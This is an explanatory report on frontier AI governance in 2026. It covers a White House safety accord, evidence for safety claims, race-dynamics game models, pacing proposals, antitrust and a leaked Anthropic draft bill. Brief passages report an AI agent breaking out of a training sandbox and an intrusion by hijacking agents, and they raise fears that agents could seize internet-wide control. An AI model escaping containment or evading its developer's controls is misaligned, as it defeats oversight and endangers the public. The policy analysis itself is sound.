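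An assessor shouldn't mark a company down for receiving a subpoena, because a subpoena is not evidence of wrongdoing. A board member or large investor can still ask each company for a summary of what it has handed over. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Anthropic has also said that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

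### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

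1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

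The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that it made self-regulation the government's official response to a series of safety failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

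The original text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, though the accord remained "nonbinding" in the Semafor report that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
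|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that it is keeping its promises |

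The dates make the accord easier to check, but companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. Each company will write its own standards, so clean audits at two companies could mean different things. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

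The commitments will change some companies much more than others. Anthropic already pays a third party to check whether it follows its procedures, and OpenAI has outside assessors working inside the company under a pilot. Either might meet the December deadline with little new effort. The Future of Life Institute found no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI, so hiring a competent auditor would be a bigger change there.

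An assessor can ask each signatory in January who its auditor is, what standard the auditor will use and whether the auditor may examine unreleased models. The answers will be more informative than an announcement that the company has met the deadline. It also matters who can edit the auditor's report and whether the public will see any of it.

### The unpublished federal review

The US government has also written a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but had not published it by September. Trump ordered the work in June, after Anthropic's Mythos raised fears about AI hacking. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), companies would submit models voluntarily, and Trump reportedly wanted them to do so 30 days before release.

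Officials finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it with selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House to ask it to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the largest developers.

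The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. It has a much weaker reason to keep secret how long a review takes, what counts as failing or what happens to a model that fails. A company that knows these rules can plan a launch around them, while a smaller rival that doesn't know them has to guess. This secrecy could therefore disadvantage small developers, although no public evidence shows that anyone intended it to.

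Leaving out open-weight developers is also a poor choice for safety, because a review before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Until the government publishes its criteria, customers should give little weight to a developer's claim that a model has been through federal review.

### Ranking the evidence

For claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, an assessor can rank the evidence roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

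| | Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general statement by the company | What the company wants people to believe | Often too vague to be wrong |
| 2 | A detailed report, such as a system card | Specific claims that someone could later disprove | The company chose the tests and ran most of them |
| 3 | A rating that relies on public documents | How companies compare in what they disclose | It repeats any errors in the documents |
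| 4 | An audit of procedures | Whether staff followed the company's rules | The rules may be weak |
| 5 | An outsider's test of the product on sale | How the safeguards hold up against that tester | It leaves out internal models and other product settings |
| 6 | An outsider's test with full access | How the model behaves with and without safeguards, and whether the company's records agree | It is rare, and often short |

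The law can make a developer's own claims stronger evidence. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a claim about that risk in a required report is more credible than the same claim in an interview.

For claims about a company's conduct, such as whether an executive overruled the safety team, the company's internal messages are better evidence than any test of the model. A regulator with a subpoena can get those messages, but an outside tester usually can't.

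Full access means an unfiltered version of the model, the relevant internal models and records, enough time, and freedom to publish. None of the checks described so far on leading closed models had all of these. METR's review of OpenAI came close, but OpenAI set the review's limits. Anyone with enough computing power can examine an open-weight model thoroughly without the developer's permission. CAISI did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although the weights contain no record of how Z.ai decided to release it.

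Evidence should also rank lower if the developer chose the tester, paid for the work or could edit the results. The Future of Life Institute's experts found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations, and saw payment by developers as one reason. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2027 will require independent audits. Independent experts may be hard to find because the field is small and people move between organizations within it. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

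High-ranking evidence is useful only if it concerns the claim being checked. Suppose OpenAI tells a bank that Astra's safeguards stop customers from using it for serious hacking. OpenAI's own refusal rates are evidence of the second kind. The outside firms looked for serious jailbreaks and found none, which is stronger evidence, though OpenAI defined what counted as serious. The UK AI Security Institute's December test is the best evidence of how well Astra can hack, but the institute had switched off the safeguards, so the test can't support a claim about them.

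## Whether developers can slow down together, and whom that would serve

A developer that delays a model to test it for longer may let a less careful rival get ahead, which could make a disaster more likely. Anthropic gave that reason in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing that the whole industry slow down together, and critics were asking whether the proposals would mainly protect the companies behind them.

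### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the problem a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Their model makes these assumptions:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts.
- Chance gives each team a level of ability. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
- Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
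- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team gets nothing.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does. The number *e* measures enmity: at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how able the others are. The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety, so the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, with a maximum of 1. A leader ahead by 0.3 would choose 0.3 at full enmity, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At half that enmity, it could choose 0.6.

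The next table gives the average chance of disaster at full enmity, assuming each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | No team knows any ability, even its own | Every team knows every ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the danger because they are likely to shrink the leader's margin. Information about rivals also raises it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to balance speed against safety. Both effects are weaker when skill matters more to winning than risk-taking does.

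A main objection is that the model has a single winner and treats safety only as a delay. Real developers share a market, replace their models every few months and can lose customers after an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that care can also help a company compete. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story makes his company look good, but if it is even partly right, a careful team falls behind less than the model assumes.

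The model is also about what teams know about each other's *ability*. Knowing that a rival is careful can have the opposite effect, as a simpler game shows.

### A game with two companies

In a hypothetical race, two equally able companies are about to launch competing models, and the winner gets a prize of 100. The winning model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the prize if its developer tested it carefully, and a 10% chance if the developer skipped the tests. If both companies test or both skip the tests, each wins half the time. If only one skips the tests, it wins 90% of the time.

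If both developers test, each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one skips testing, it can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, and the one that tests can expect 0.1 × 0.98 × 100 = 9.8. If both skip, each can expect 45.

| Payoff to a company that… | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| tests | 49 | 9.8 |
| skips | 81 | 45 |

Each company does better by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and end up with 45 instead of 49, which is a small loss to them but exposes the public to five times the chance of disaster.

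Now suppose each company also loses 1,000 if there is a disaster, through lawsuits, a ban, or harm to its own people and property. When only one company skips, the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%, so each company's expected payoff falls by 92.

| Payoff to a company that… | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| tests | 29 | −82.2 |
| skips | −11 | −55 |

Each company now does best by matching the other. Testing is the better choice if a company thinks its rival is more than about 40% likely to test, so credible evidence about a rival can change what a company does. Matching is best only if each company would lose between about 444 and 4,400 in a disaster. If the loss would be smaller, skipping testing is always better, and if it would be larger, testing is always better.

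The figures are invented, but they help in judging real proposals. An agreement is fragile if one company would lose little in a disaster, because that company will skip testing anyway, and the other is then better off skipping too. In the first version of the game, a regulator can get both companies to test by setting a penalty of more than 35.2 for skipping, since testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the penalty has to be twice as large.

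### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

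He doesn't want companies to stop training. He wants them to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Time alone achieves nothing, as Amodei recognises: he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple to learn much from. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes a similar distinction between restraining capabilities and making progress on safety. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

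Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

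In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei listed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait a set period before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

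An evaluator inside the company could use dates and access logs to check whether it observed a waiting period, provided everyone agreed on when a model counts as new and what counts as using it for research. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shorter period Amodei wants in law, so Anthropic is not yet doing what it asks the government to require. An assessor should also find out how the computing power was used during the six-week delay. If Anthropic used it for other training, the company gave up less by waiting and the delay slowed progress less.

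Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks pay attention to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, but a private evaluator such as METR has no such power. An embedded evaluator can still supply the evidence that moves a company past the 40% mark in the second game, but can do little about a company that would skip the tests anyway.

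China is the largest gap, because Amodei's second step covers only democracies. He leaves Chinese developers to diplomacy and wants to keep American export controls. A six-week delay at every closed American developer would use up about a fifth of their lead in hacking over GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI measured at six to seven months. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing China down. Diplomacy has at least begun. The White House set up an incident hotline with China in September, and the November essay in *Qiushi* suggests that the Communist Party takes loss of control seriously.

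### OpenAI's standards and limits

OpenAI began by calling for international standards. In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Certified members would get access to frontier models and markets. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

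Unlike a pact among American companies, this plan could put pressure on Chinese developers, who would lose customers if they were excluded. The pressure would be weaker on a developer that gives its weights away, and certification would not make it possible to recall weights that people already have. The forum's members would also still have to agree on the standards that determine what it measures.

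On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit competition with driving progress and preventing concentration of power.

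Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, the proposal therefore binds nobody, American or Chinese. OpenAI has given some evidence that it will slow down even when this puts it at a disadvantage. In September, after an agent had broken out of a training sandbox, the company paused work on its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". To judge that evidence, an assessor would need to know how long the pause lasted and what it delayed.

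### Perplexity as a yardstick

The measure Altman and Brockman suggest comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a 25% chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

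OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If the industry set a limit on loss 0.05 below that of today's best model, developers would reach it in less than four months at the new rate, compared with 27 months at the old one. A limit that looks generous when companies agree on it could therefore take effect before anyone has built the safeguards.

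Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He also argued that companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

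OpenAI's data support the first point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and the end of 2025, including its reasoning models. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models split text into fragments differently and are trained on different data.

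Limiting perplexity still has some advantages. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it to limiting computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently. According to Kaplan, Pachocki also wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". A sensible version would combine loss with tests of the finished model, and have a neutral body score every company's models on the same secret text.

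That body should probably keep the scores from the companies' rivals. Pachocki accepted that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and in the race model, knowing rivals' positions makes a disaster more likely. Evidence that a rival has kept to a limit helps developers cooperate, but knowing its exact position in the race mostly doesn't.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Who would check | Chinese and open-weight developers |
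|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, first step | Adherence to safety practices, incidents, alignment during training | Outside evaluators inside each company | Only if their governments require it |
| Amodei, speed limit | Days before a new model helps build the next | Embedded evaluators, with a regulator if it becomes law | A US law would not control training in China |
| Altman's forum | Compliance with standards still to be agreed | An international body | Indirectly, through access to markets and models |
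| Altman and Brockman's limits | Perplexity, and proof of safeguards | Not specified | Invited, with no means of enforcement |
| Kaplan's reply | Shared measures that cover more than loss | A matter for the proposed collaboration | Not bound by an exchange of data between two companies |

Anyone can measure an open-weight model's loss after release if the developer publishes the pretrained version. That is too late for a limit meant to apply before or during training.

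### Whether companies may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They would usually judge a joint safety standard by the rule of reason. An agreement to delay the release of better products looks more like a cartel restricting output, so companies have reason to fear that courts would condemn it automatically.

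Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

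Similar statements don't prove an agreement, because a company may lawfully slow down for its own reasons, even after seeing a rival do it. A promise to slow down *if* the rival does is legally riskier, because the rival can accept it. According to Lawfare, a leading company has publicly said it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. In the second game, a conditional promise like this could make both companies safer, so the most useful statement a developer can make may also carry the most legal risk.

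AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

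Other officials want the companies to cooperate. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

A broad antitrust exemption is hard to justify because much of this cooperation may not need one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Lawfare proposes narrower remedies, such as a safe harbour modelled on the one for sharing information about cyberattacks, or official guidance that regulators will judge safety research by the rule of reason. Companies can also lobby together for a law that sets the pace of AI development, which they could follow without a private agreement.

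If Congress does grant an antitrust exemption, it should be temporary, cover named safety measures and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. A government official should attend the talks. If a developer blames antitrust law for its failure to slow down, an assessor can ask for evidence that it sought a review from the Justice Department, which reviews proposed business conduct on request.

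### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if his concern is genuine, a slowdown that preserves the current order would benefit his company. Slower competition could also let the leading companies spend less on training and keep their prices high.

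Competition from open-weight models gives developers of closed models another motive. Open-weight models can do some of the same work for a small fraction of the price. Their developers could not meet a rule that required continuous monitoring or the ability to switch off every copy, so such a rule would protect the more expensive closed models. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require.

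O'Callahan, who signed a July petition for pacing, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere. Constantin puts the number of signatories at 1,134. That is good evidence that many employees are worried, but a sincere person can still support a rule that benefits their employer. A more relevant reply, from Lawfare, is that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

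The design of a rule is better evidence than the motives of its supporters. These questions help to separate a safety rule from a barrier to rivals:

1. Who reaches the limit first? A cap on capability stops the leader and lets followers catch up, whereas an expensive licence hurts the followers most.
2. Do the costs rise with a company's size and the danger of its models, or are they the same for everyone?
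3. Does the rule restrict dangerous models, or a rival's whole way of doing business?
4. Does it remove protections that the public already has?
5. Does the company ask for the same thing in private as in public?

A capability limit is a poor way to exclude cheaper rivals, because it would give Z.ai and DeepSeek time to match the leaders. That is one reason American companies are unlikely to accept a limit that doesn't cover China. Fixed compliance costs and bans on open weights deserve more suspicion as ways to exclude rivals.

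### Anthropic's draft bill

A leaked document makes it possible to try these questions on a company that asks for regulation. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
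- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.
- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the bill would have a federal judge rather than an agency decide whether to halt a model, and it would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

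The draft does not look much like an attempt to shut out cheaper rivals. Whether a model is blocked depends on the danger it poses, not on whether its weights are open. Evaluators' fees would be a bigger burden for a small frontier developer than for Anthropic, but having to register without needing a licence is a light requirement.

It does much worse on the last two questions. Overriding state laws would remove protections that already exist. In July, Axios had described Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block a release immediately, but the draft required the government to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. That is hard to do before a release, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

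Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. This charge of self-interest differs from the charge that a company wants regulation to keep rivals out. A company with that aim would ask for strict rules that it could afford to meet, whereas the draft would set fairly loose rules and replace some stricter ones.

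Anthropic said its draft bill reflected proposals it had been making openly since June. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, added that Anthropic sent the draft to a few congressional offices that had asked what the ideas would look like as a bill. He said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to include. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft need not be a company's ideal law, but thinks offering weak terms at the start makes a weak law more likely.

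The company also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. These positions answer the main criticism of the override, and they would put some burden on Anthropic.

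Anthropic will soon have a chance to put its proposals into a bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the prospects for AI legislation, though the White House may resist. A board member or large investor can ask Anthropic, and any other developer that calls for regulation, for every draft it gives to legislators. Any difference between those drafts and the company's public essays will show which parts of a slowdown the company is willing to give up.
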